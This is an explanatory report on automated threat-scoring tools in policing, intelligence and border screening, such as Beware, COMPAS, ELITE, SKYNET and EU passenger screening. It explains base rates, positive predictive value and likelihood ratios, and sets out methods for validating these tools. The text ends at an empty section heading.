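# Automated Threat Assessment in Policing and Intelligence: Accuracy and Accountability

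## What is an automated threat assessment tool, and where are they used?

An automated threat assessment tool is software that uses records about a person, address or event to estimate how dangerous that person, address or event is. The estimate, called a threat score in this report, is usually a number or a category such as "high" or "red". Police forces use these tools to prepare for emergency calls, and protective services use them to sort the threats that judges and politicians receive. Border and immigration agencies use them, or similar tools, to decide whom to look at first. Courts use similar software when they set bail.

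The United States publishes little about its automated threat assessment tools, though more than most governments do about theirs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the border and immigration agencies, keeps a public inventory of its AI systems. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), DHS rated 35 of the law-enforcement entries for 2025 "high impact", meaning that officials rely on the output as a main ground for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The law-enforcement entries range from social media analysis to an underwater vehicle, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much threat scoring DHS does.

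### From data to action

An invented example shows the stages. A police force uses software to warn its officers before they reach a call. When a call comes in about a 23-year-old man, the software looks him up in police and court records. Its designers chose five items and gave each a weight: 4 points for a conviction for violence in the past five years, 3 for any weapons offence, 2 for a call to his address about threats in the past year, 1 for an outstanding warrant and 1 for being under 25. The man has a weapons offence, and a neighbour rang the police about threats last spring, so his score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, out of a possible 11.

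The tool's designers decide how much weight each item gets, such as giving a weapons offence three times the weight of youth. They may have asked experienced officers what worries them, or counted how often each item appeared in the files of people who later attacked someone.

A dispatcher can't use a score of 6 until the police force sets a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert, or flag. To choose one, the force scores 1,000 people from past calls whose outcomes it knows. Of these people, 20 became violent. A threshold of 5 would have flagged 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 people who did no harm. A threshold of 7 would have flagged only 10 of the violent people, but just 29 of the harmless ones. Which is better depends on how the force weighs a missed attack against a needless show of force, and on how many warnings its dispatchers can follow up. The force picks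 5, so the system flags the young man, which it would not have done with a threshold of 7.

The flag then appears as a red banner on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher sends a second car and tells the officers to expect a weapon. The officers at the door act on that warning without being told about the five items, the score of 6 or the 98 harmless people.

Police in Fresno, California, used an automated threat assessment tool called Beware, from the company Intrado. The Cullman Times' *The new way police are surveilling you* (2016), a reprint of a Washington Post report, described an operator at police headquarters who looked up a man while officers raced to a 911 call about threats to his ex-girlfriend. The software searched arrest reports, property records, commercial databases and the man's social media posts, and rated him red, the highest of three colour-coded threat levels. ABC30,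 a local television station, reported that the colour was based on a numerical risk index; its own reporter scored zero and was rated green. Intrado did not disclose how the algorithm calculated threat levels, according to The Washington Times (2016), so nobody in Fresno could recalculate a resident's rating.

Fresno's police department said that officers never saw the score itself and that it only helped dispatchers guide the response (Walsh, 2016, *Some Police Now Analyze Your “Threat Score”*). The department meant this to ease concerns about heavy-handed policing, but it does so only in part, because an officer who hears a warning over the radio is still influenced by the score and has no means to question it.

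Beware rated addresses as well as people, and a person's rating could differ from that of their home. ABA Journal's *This high-tech police department trawls social media, license plates* reported that when a city council member asked the police for his own rating, the software did not rate him a threat but rated his home yellow, possibly because of someone else. After a contentious council hearing, the police began working with Intrado to switch off the colours, according to Privacy International's *New police technologies assign individual "threat scores"*.

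### The basic accuracy terms

Most arguments about these tools depend on four measures, which we can define using the invented force's 1,000 past cases with the threshold at 5.

| | Became violent | Did no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the outcome in question, here 20 of 1,000 people, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the tool flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people that the tool flags, 98 of 980, or 10%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, 16 of 114, or about 14%.

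People often confuse sensitivity with PPV, and the confusion does real harm. The tool in this example catches 80% of violent people, but a person it flags is only 14% likely to be violent, mostly because so few of the people screened are violent. Someone who confuses the two measures would put that likelihood at 80%. A dispatcher deciding how to respond to a flag needs the PPV, but a vendor's single accuracy figure may be a different measure.

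Real PPVs can be just as low. EPIC's *AI in Law Enforcement*, a survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, describes a 2016 ProPublica investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending. Reporters compared COMPAS scores with what defendants in Florida did over the next two years. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% did so. For crimes of any sort, 61% of those marked as likely to reoffend were arrested again. A tool's PPV therefore depends on the outcome being predicted, so a PPV for crime in general is not evidence of how well the tool predicts violence.

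### Five kinds of tool

The simplest tools are points lists like the one above. A designer chooses the items and their weights, and anyone with the list can recalculate a score by hand. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed one such list, the Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial. It assigns points for factors such as past convictions and missed court dates. Police tools can use the same method.

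In a machine-learned prediction, software sets the weights. It searches past cases for the combination of facts that best separates the people who went on to offend from the people who did not, and it may use far more facts than would fit on a sheet. COMPAS is an early and fairly simple relative, with weights that its maker, Northpointe, fitted statistically to the records of past offenders. EPIC notes that Northpointe has named education and employment among the factors but has not shared the calculation. A defendant can thus learn the score without learning what produced it. (Police have also used software to forecast where crime will happen; those forecasts score places, and most of the tools here score people.)

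Computerised questionnaires rely on a human assessor to gather the facts. The security firm Gavin de Becker and Associates developed one such tool, MOSAIC, before 1992. The assessor answers a series of multiple-choice questions about a case, and MOSAIC converts the answers into a rating from 1 to 10 with a written report. The US Capitol Police use it to assess threats against members of Congress, and other versions cover domestic abuse, workplaces and schools.

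Laurence Steinberg, a professor who had not seen the school version of MOSAIC, wrote in the New York Times in 2000 that trying to pick out the dozen or so students a year who might kill, in a nation of 90,000 schools, was hopeless. His objection applies to every tool in this report. De Becker answered that schools used MOSAIC only on students who had already made a threat, never on students at large. That restriction should raise the base rate, and with it the PPV, but it does not show how high either one is.

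Rule-based traveller screening covers everybody who books a ticket. The system compares each traveller's details with rules that officials have written in advance and selects some people for a closer look. *Eight Problems With Police “Threat Scores”* (Stanley, 2016), an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes CAPPS II, the US Transportation Security Administration's plan to check about 100 million flyers a year against commercial data and give each one a red, yellow or green light. The government abandoned the plan after a fight of about five years, according to the ACLU essay, so CAPPS II shows what officials wanted from such a system but provides no evidence of how well one performs.

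Finally, language and image models flag material rather than people, at least at first. An image model might flag a shape on camera that resembles a gun. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from the United States, runs tips from the public through a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the department's inventory, describes a model that summarises each tip and helps staff find the urgent ones sooner. Such a model need not produce a score, but its urgent label still acts as a kind of threshold, because a tip without the label may wait longer to be read.

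Products can be hard to assign to one type. Beware's formula was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it was a points list or had been learned from data. The ACLU's Stanley doubted that Beware used machine learning.

### ELITE, a score for an address

The tool that has drawn the most attention in 2026 is ELITE, which the data company Palantir built and ICE officers use. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which revealed the tool in January 2026, described a map of potential deportation targets with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's current address. The tool does not score how dangerous the person is. 404 Media later published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The score is out of 100, and the data come from the health department and the citizenship agency, among other sources, according to The New Republic's *ICE Is Using a Terrifying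 Palantir App to Determine Where to Raid*. Officers can pick one target or draw a shape on the map and select everyone inside it.

A score of 90 in ELITE therefore means that the software rates the address as very likely to be right. It does not measure whether the person is violent, so strictly it is not a threat score, but it passes through the same stages as one, including a threshold. The New Republic quotes an ICE officer's sworn testimony that a team would not go to a house with a single pin and a likelihood of about 10 percent, but would go where the pins were denser. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* criticises the system for favouring whole neighbourhoods over certainty about any one address.

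The public does not know how often ELITE's addresses are correct. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found that, as late as September, the public record still lacked precise information on the tool's data sources or accuracy. The nearest thing to evidence comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reported that the judge pointed to testimony that the leads were "generally speaking" "not accurate". That is an impression from the field and should not be treated as a PPV. It still reflects poorly on an app that, as five ICE officials told Loftus (2026) for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, is standard on every deportation officer's phone.

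### Prediction, identification and decision

The Oregon case also shows why it helps to distinguish predicting a threat from identifying a suspect. A better check can establish who someone is on the spot, whereas a prediction concerns something that has not happened yet. During the arrests, an officer photographed the lead plaintiff and ran her picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching application. Biometric Update reports that the search returned only a "similar person", and that a second picture brought up somebody else. The judge observed that nothing short of fingerprints would have given certainty.

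The two kinds of error can also compound. In the same operation, officers watched a man get into a van, checked the number plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. Even a perfectly accurate score for the owner would have been no use if the driver was someone else.

Whether a tool recommends or decides affects who answers for the result, and on this point the official account of ELITE differs from its reported use. In its inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, DHS describes a language model that extracts addresses from rap sheets and warrants. According to the entry, officers review the output before they act, so it is not a "principal basis" for decisions about anyone, and DHS rated the tool not high-impact. Just Security, a legal-analysis site, criticised earlier DHS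 ratings that also relied on human review, because the output could still feed an investigation or a prosecution.

The department is right that a person makes every arrest. But the user guide calls ELITE a "targeting tool", and according to the officer's testimony, a team avoids a house when the tool gives it a low number and goes to a block of flats when it shows a cluster of pins there. Deciding where to send armed officers at dawn affects the people who live there, even if nobody has yet chosen whom to arrest.

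In February 2026 the Oregon court issued a preliminary injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, it forbids warrantless immigration arrests in the state unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. It does not forbid ELITE, so agents can still use the tool for leads. The government appealed in April.

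## How often is a "high threat" flag correct?

About one flag in seven was correct in the invented police force, where 2% of the people screened became violent. Border agencies and intelligence services usually look for much rarer threats. The rarer the threat, the larger the share of flagged people who are harmless, so even a very good tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### How the base rate drives the PPV

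Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the PPV from three numbers. An agency's correct flags equal the number of people screened × the base rate × the sensitivity. Its wrong flags equal the number screened × (1 − base rate) × the false positive rate. When we divide the correct flags by the wrong ones, the number screened cancels out:

correct flags ÷ wrong flags = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

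The odds that someone is a threat before the software assesses them are base rate ÷ (1 − base rate). A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ false positive rate. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 1 flags dangerous and harmless people at the same rate, so a flag doesn't change the odds. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the probability that a flag is correct, equals the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

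For the police force, the odds beforehand were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio was 80% ÷ 10% = 8. Multiplying the two gives odds of 8 to 49 that a flag was correct, so the PPV was 8 ÷ 57, or 14%, as before.

In another, larger hypothetical case, an agency screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. Its tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.8%, so its likelihood ratio is 100.

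| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 7,999 | 8,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 991,901 | 991,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 80 of the 8,079 flags are correct, a PPV of 1%, so an officer who treats everyone flagged as a probable threat will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a person is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

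An overall accuracy figure would hide how often the tool's flags are wrong. The tool classifies 99.2% of the million people correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that, but software that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99.99%.

Better sensitivity would barely raise the PPV, which would reach only 1.2% even if the tool caught all 100 threats. Cutting the false positive rate alone by 90%, to 0.08%, would raise the PPV to 9%.

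The agency could also screen only people who have already threatened someone, which is how de Becker said schools used MOSAIC. Suppose this group has 5,000 people and includes 50 of the 100 threats. The base rate is then 1%, and the same tool would produce 40 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, a PPV of about 50%. However, the agency would not screen the other 50 threats. The tool may also be less accurate in this group, because everyone in it has made a threat and the tool can't use that history to tell them apart.

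This arithmetic is not new, and it applies equally to polygraph screening of employees. In *Entries Tagged "false positives"*, the security writer Bruce Schneier considered a system that searches everyone's data for terrorist plots. He calculated that even if the system were 99.9999% accurate in avoiding false alarms, the police would have to investigate 2,750 false alarms a day.

### How strong are real tools?

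Whether real tools can overcome a low base rate depends on their likelihood ratios, which developers seldom publish. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) estimated these ratios for the pretrial tools that US courts use on more than a million defendants a year, and asked how strong a tool must be for a "high risk of violence" flag to be right at least half the time. In most places, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their cases end.

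For half of all "high threat" flags to be correct (a PPV of 50%), the likelihood ratio has to equal the number of harmless people for each dangerous one. At a base rate of 3%, the ratio needed is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. The table shows the ratio needed at several base rates and the PPV COMPAS would have at each, based on the likelihood ratio of 4.3 that he calculated for it.

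| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a 50% PPV | PPV with a likelihood ratio of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% |

In ProPublica's data on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to 39.6% of those who went on to commit a violent offence and 9.2% of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Given the sample size, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1 to 5.8.

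The PPV of 47% for Broward County is much higher than ProPublica's own figure of 20% for violent crime. A stricter cutoff for "high risk" or a different selection of defendants could explain the gap, which Pollanen does not discuss. The base rate in his sample, 17.3%, is also well above the usual pretrial rate. Even for the same tool, PPV depends on the threshold and the group of people assessed.

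The evidence for other tools is less direct, because Pollanen infers their likelihood ratios mostly from the AUC, the measure validation studies usually report. The AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. He cites a review of 19 tools with a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a statewide study of the Public Safety Assessment that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. He argues that an AUC of about 0.70 generally corresponds to a likelihood ratio below 5 at the thresholds courts use.

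A respectable AUC can be misleading because it compares one dangerous person with one harmless person, however rare dangerous people are. A court with a base rate of 3% has 32 harmless defendants for each dangerous one, and any of them could be falsely flagged. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% when half the people screened are dangerous, but about 10% when 3% are.

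An agency can raise the likelihood ratio by raising the threshold. With a threshold of 7 instead of 5, the invented police force would have had a likelihood ratio of about 17 and a PPV of 26%, but missed half of the violent people. Pollanen accepts that the Public Safety Assessment could exceed a 50% PPV this way. It would then flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones. His "wall" is therefore better understood as a steep trade-off than as a strict limit on what any flag can achieve.

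### Why recalibration does not help

A developer may recalibrate a tool whose scores are misleading. Suppose a tool gives each defendant in a group a 60% chance of violence, and 11% of them become violent. Recalibration changes the 60% to 11%. This is an improvement because a judge who reads "11%" is less likely to overreact than one who reads "60%" or "high".

Pollanen proves that if a new scale keeps everyone in the same order, a threshold set at the matching point flags exactly the same people as before. The sensitivity and false positive rate don't change, so neither do the likelihood ratio and the positive predictive value (PPV). To better distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones, the developer needs better information or a better way of combining it, and Pollanen doubts that criminal records contain much more useful information.

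### What heavier policing does to a flag

Criminal records also depend on how closely the police watch a neighbourhood. Pollanen built a simple model to isolate this effect. In the model, a tool counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as past arrests and missed court dates, and flags anyone with enough of them. Two groups have the same base rate of violence, 3%, and violent people in both groups are equally likely to have each marker. The only difference is that each marker appears in the records of 15% of harmless people in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed group.

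The tool flags 62.4% of violent people in both groups. Its false positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed one, because harmless people are far more likely to have several markers by chance where police assign more of them. The share of flags that are correct (the PPV) therefore falls from 64% in the lightly policed group to 11% in the heavily policed one, even though the software and the rate of violence are the same.

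Pollanen calculated these results from numbers he chose, and nobody observed them in the field, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 64% requires a likelihood ratio of 57, roughly ten times the best he finds in any real tool. If violent people in the heavily policed group also have more markers, which seems likely, the gap narrows from about sixfold to about fivefold.

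The Broward County data are consistent with the model but don't prove it, because they cannot separate the effect of policing from other causes. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, but among defendants with no violent reoffence, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.9 times as often as white defendants (14.2% against 4.9%). The data also count an arrest as an offence, so heavier policing can cause some flags to be counted as correct that would otherwise have been counted as false alarms, which may inflate the measured PPV.

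### How far the pretrial results carry

The most serious problem with Pollanen's analysis is that he can observe only defendants whom judges released. If judges hold the most dangerous people, the base rate among all defendants is higher than in his data, and a tool needs a lower likelihood ratio than he calculates. He replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the required ratio only to about 16. That is a good reply for pretrial tools, but it depends on his estimate that their likelihood ratios are no higher than 6.

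That estimate rests on one public dataset and on AUCs from studies of courts, so it should not be applied to intelligence work. An intelligence service may hold intercepted messages or an informant's report, which can be much stronger evidence than a list of old convictions. The same formula still applies, though, and the low base rate in intelligence work makes a flag less likely to be correct. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 9,999 for half of its flags to be correct.

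### SKYNET

Intelligence services rarely publish their error rates, but a leak revealed some from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides that The Intercept published in 2015, describes an attempt to find couriers for militant groups through their phones. Analysts took a handful of phones that known couriers used and searched about 55 million phones in Pakistan for similar patterns of use. They used metadata (records such as where and when a phone connects), not the content of calls.

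To test the software, the NSA analysts took seven known courier phones, held back one at a time and trained the software on the other six. They checked whether it could pick out the held-back phone from 100,000 chosen at random, whose owners they assumed to be innocent. With the threshold set so that the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. Additional training data cut this to 0.008%, according to the NSA. The likelihood ratio is 50% ÷ 0.008%, or 6,250, about a thousand times the top of Pollanen's range.

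Even so, a search of 55 million phones would produce about 4,400 false flags at the lower rate and 99,000 at the higher one. The public does not know how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the software would catch 500 of them among about 4,900 flags at the lower rate, for a PPV of 10%. At that rate, half the flags would be correct only if Pakistan had 8,800 couriers.

These estimates are generous because they assume that the software would perform as well in use as it did in testing. Seven phones are far too few to establish that the software finds half of all couriers. If the analysts used the same 100,000 random phones for both tests, a rate of 0.008% means that only eight were wrongly flagged, and a few more or fewer would have changed the rate considerably. An expert quoted in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* said the method was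 good but the training data were unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

The analysts tried to check the software in the field. Of the 100 phones it ranked highest, the agency was already monitoring 46 times as many as expected by chance. The analysts reasonably took this as a hopeful sign, but the agency monitors people it already suspects, and those suspicions may be wrong. For example, the NSA analysts labelled Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera reporter, a member of a terrorist group because of his trips to Peshawar and Lahore, but a journalist who covers militants has good reason to make the same kinds of trips as their couriers.

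In 2016 some press reports suggested that SKYNET's errors might have killed thousands of people. SC Magazine called this unlikely. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* noted that Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, had also challenged the press accounts, although the data scientist Patrick Ball was highly critical of the program. The sceptics have a point, since a mistaken flag in a test is no evidence that a strike followed. Still, given the program's error rates, a SKYNET flag alone would have been a very poor reason for a strike.

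### Airline passengers in the European Union

The European Union has published a figure closer to a real PPV. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people. It also applies criteria that officials set in advance, such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. Staff must review every match by hand before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

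The European Commission (2020) reported how many passengers got through each stage. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers passed on after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of flags that staff discarded | 84% | 81% |

The Court of Justice of the European Union later described this as at least five wrong out of six people identified, which is roughly right, though the share of wrong flags was slightly lower in 2019. At most 16% to 19% of the flags were correct. The real PPV is probably lower, because a passenger passed on to the police is not necessarily a terrorist or a serious criminal, and the Commission did not report how many were.

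The figure may also understate the software's accuracy. Some countries tell their units not to forward a match if the offence falls outside the directive, so staff may discard a flag that correctly identified a wanted person. The totals also combine database matches with flags based on travel patterns. A database match mostly depends on identity, and the typical error is flagging a passenger who shares a name with someone on a list. The combined figures therefore do not show how well the travel criteria predict anything.

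The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, blamed many of the false matches on poor data. Airlines collect booking details to sell tickets, and the records often lack the date of birth an official would need to tell apart two people with the same name. Better records could therefore raise the PPV without any change to the software.

The Board also applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers and estimated that the software would flag about 5.5 million of them in a year, of whom staff would clear about 4.4 million. These figures only indicate scale, because not every flight is covered.

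The Commission countered by citing several successes. In one case, the travel criteria flagged a passenger who might have been heading for a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed his involvement with a violent extremist group. The European Data Protection Board was not persuaded by thirteen brief case studies, and pointed out that one of the people caught, a convicted drug offender on the run, would have set off an alert at passport control anyway. Neither side could say how many dangerous passengers the software missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

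The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) considered the issue in case C-817/19, brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains. The judges called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" but upheld the directive because the screening had already found some dangerous passengers. They added that the screening's suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly.

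The Court therefore required staff to review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and to pass it on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion. The authorities may not base a decision that seriously affects a passenger on the automated result alone, and if the reviewer and the software disagree, they must follow the reviewer's conclusion. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, because staff might not be able to tell why such a system had flagged someone.

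EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that an error rate of five in six should have been ample proof that the screening was unsuitable. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, criticized the Court more modestly for never saying how many false positives would be too many.

### When is a flag worth acting on?

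No single error rate can answer that, because it depends on what officials do with a flag. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, compared with leaving the person alone. On average, acting is worthwhile if

PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

which rearranges to

PPV > C ÷ (B + C)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, acting on flags does more good than harm overall only when more than half of them are correct (a PPV above 50%). A PPV of just over 0.1% is enough if a right action does 999 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

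The best defence of threat screening is that a flag can be worth checking even when it is probably wrong, and this holds when the action taken is mild. The agency in the earlier example had 8,079 flags and a PPV of 1%. An analyst who took fifteen minutes per file would need about 2,000 hours to review them, or roughly one person's working year. If the tool is as accurate as assumed, about 80 of the flags are real threats. Most people would think the review worthwhile, even though the analyst would find nothing in 99 out of 100 files.

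But if the agency detained the people it flagged, at the same PPV it would lock up 100 harmless people for every real threat. Pollanen reports that the legal scholars Stevenson and Mayson weighed the harms and benefits of pretrial detention and concluded that the chance of a serious crime must be substantially higher than 50% to justify it. A PPV of 1% falls below that threshold, as do the 12% he projects for COMPAS at a 3% base rate and the maximum of 19% for EU passenger screening. Pollanen says his results do not rule out using predictions for measures that leave people at liberty.

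Even if B outweighs C for detention because a bomb on an aircraft can kill hundreds of people, the agency should compare detaining everyone flagged with milder responses as well as with doing nothing. If a quick check of the files would find most of the same threats, the added benefit of immediate detention is only the few extra threats it stops, while all the harmless people flagged are still detained. The case for detention is stronger when there is no time for a check, as when a flagged passenger is about to board. Even then, officials can search the passenger's bag, which is far less harmful to the passenger than detention.

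However, the check must use new evidence. Suppose the analyst keeps all 80 real threats and clears 98% of the harmless people by looking at facts the software never had. About 160 harmless people remain, and the PPV rises from 1% to 33%. That could justify an interview or a closer investigation, but it is still too low for detention. An analyst who only rereads the records behind the score will clear far fewer people, because the same records made them look dangerous to the software.

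The harm from a wrong action, C, is also easy to underestimate, because the agency estimating it rarely suffers it. A single extra check of a file has almost no effect on a traveller, but a man who shares a name with a fugitive may face questions at every border he crosses. If a wrong Beware rating led officers in Fresno to expect a gun, C would include the risk that they would shoot someone.

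## How can anyone test whether a threat score works?

The PPVs in the previous section are only as reliable as the sensitivities and false positive rates used to calculate them. The standard way to measure these rates is validation, which means testing a tool against known outcomes in cases that its developers did not use to build it. Weather forecasters can do this daily because they can observe the next day's weather, and their forecasts don't change it. When police predict violence, they often can't observe the outcome, and they may change it by acting on the prediction.

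### Why outcomes are hard to observe

Nobody has a list of every offence, so tests count arrests, charges or reported crimes instead. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, 30 of them assault someone within a year, and police arrest 12 of those 30. A test based on arrests would put the PPV at 12% when it is 30%. If police in the next town arrest 20 of 30 such people, the same tool will appear to work better there. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, which presents the conclusions of an Oxford working group of academics and police staff, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests measure how well a tool predicts recorded outcomes. They think good tools can reduce the problem, particularly by concentrating on violent crime.

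A successful response to a flag also makes the flag look wrong. If police arrest a suspected abuser, they may prevent the next assault, and their records will then show a flagged man who committed no further violence. Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence or Backlash?*, studied more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands and found that an arrest cut further calls over the next year by 51%. Suppose a tool flags 100 men, 40 of whom would be violent again without an arrest. If police arrest all 100 and this halves the number who reoffend, the records will show a PPV of 20% instead of 40%. Developers who retrain the software on those records will train it to underestimate the risk from similar men.

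A force with poor results could therefore claim that its flags were right and its officers prevented the harm. Researchers have tested that explanation in Greater Manchester, where officers at a domestic abuse call ask the victim 28 standard questions, known as DASH, and grade the case as standard, medium or high risk. The officers make these predictions without software, but the testing problem is the same. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened in each case without any intervention. After this correction, more of the "high risk" grades counted as correct, but the officers' skill was still fairly low. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) also found low performance after the correction, sometimes worse than chance.

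The correction may have made little difference because the response to the risk assessments prevented little violence, and so could not have made many correct predictions look wrong. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk-assessment process had no discernible effect on later violence. This estimate assumes that the researchers had data on everything that influenced both who received help and who reoffended, which Grogger calls a strong assumption.

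An agency that investigates only the people it flags never learns whom it missed. Greater Manchester Police recorded every domestic abuse call, so Grogger could follow roughly 154,000 incidents between 2014 and 2019, whatever risk grade the officer gave. Of the cases that led to a call about serious violence or a sexual offence within a year, officers had graded 88.8% below high risk. Their grades had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. These two figures imply that officers graded as high risk about 11% of the cases that led to such a call and 8% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

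A tool that passes a test can also stop working when its data change. The invented police force in the first section gave the 23-year-old man 2 of his 6 points because a neighbour had rung about threats. If the force moves such reports to a website that the software can't read, his score falls to 4, below the threshold of 5, and the dispatcher no longer gets a warning even though he is as dangerous as before.

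In intelligence work, outcomes are usually secret, and even the agency may not know them. The NSA, for example, had only seven known couriers and its own suspicions to check SKYNET against. An independent tester with a security clearance could examine secret outcomes, but would still lack any the agency never discovered.

### Four ways to test a score

The cheapest design is a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside some past cases, builds the tool on the rest and then scores the ones set aside. Black-box studies in forensic science are similar, in that they give examiners samples whose source the organisers already know. The best cases to hold out are later ones or ones from another area, because a random sample of the same records has the same quirks as the rest. Kent and colleagues use COMPAS to show what can happen without such a test. Its developers worked mainly with data on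 men, and a later study found that the tool systematically overestimated the risk for women, who reoffend less.

Early tests can overstate a threat score's accuracy. In 2020 Futurism reported on a British system meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Early tests had put its accuracy in the high 70s, but it turned out to be right less than 20% of the time, and the police forces involved stopped developing it.

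A held-out test also needs a baseline for comparison. Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, in *Comparing Conventional and Machine Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse*, compared the predictions from the police's standard procedure with a rule that used only the base rate and so predicted that nobody would be violent again. The rule was more accurate, but it would be useless for protecting anyone, so a fair comparison must also count the dangerous cases each method misses.

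Held-out cases are old, and police may already have intervened in many of them. In a silent trial, the software scores people as they come to police attention, but the scores are hidden from officers. Months later, the evaluators compare the scores with what happened. Because no officer acted on the scores, they cannot have prevented the outcomes they predicted. A silent trial also uses the data as the force receives it, with some records late or missing. Ordinary policing can still affect the outcomes, since officers will arrest people for other reasons, and the trial can't show how officers would use the scores.

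One objection to such a trial is that the force would leave warnings unused while people got hurt. I think this objection is weak before a tool is in use, because the force doesn't yet know whether the warnings are any good, and a trial takes away no existing protection. The objection is much stronger once officers rely on the tool. Kent and colleagues regard it as "entirely problematic" to switch off a working model and let preventable harm happen just to measure the model's accuracy.

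An agency can test a threat score without switching the tool off entirely by having software hide a random half of the flags from officers, who respond to the rest as usual. Outcomes in the hidden half give the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that prove correct, unaffected by the officers' response. The difference in violence between the two halves shows how much the response achieves. It is useful to measure these separately because an accurate flag does no good if the response to it doesn't work.

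The force can limit the risk by running the lottery only where it would have to make an arbitrary choice anyway. If a team has time to visit 30 of the 60 people flagged in a week, drawing the 30 by lot doesn't reduce the number of visits, although the people with the highest scores may lose their priority. The force could also confine the lottery to people whose scores are just above or below the threshold. Kent and colleagues suggest that trials which randomise whole groups, such as police districts, might separate a tool's accuracy from the effect of intervention, but these would need a lot of money and national approval.

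Ordinary practice sometimes comes close to random assignment. In the West Midlands, call handlers' choice of which officers to send was close to random once Amaral and colleagues allowed for the circumstances, and some officers were much more willing to arrest than others. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of an arrest without asking anyone to withhold one.

These designs show what a tool misses only if someone also follows up people it did not flag. A random audit does this by drawing names from everyone below the threshold and investigating them as thoroughly as the flagged people. If an agency looks harder at flagged people, it will find more wrongdoing among them even if the flags are worthless. An audit also intrudes on people the agency has no reason to suspect, so where possible it should rely on existing records, as the Manchester research did.

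### How many cases a test needs

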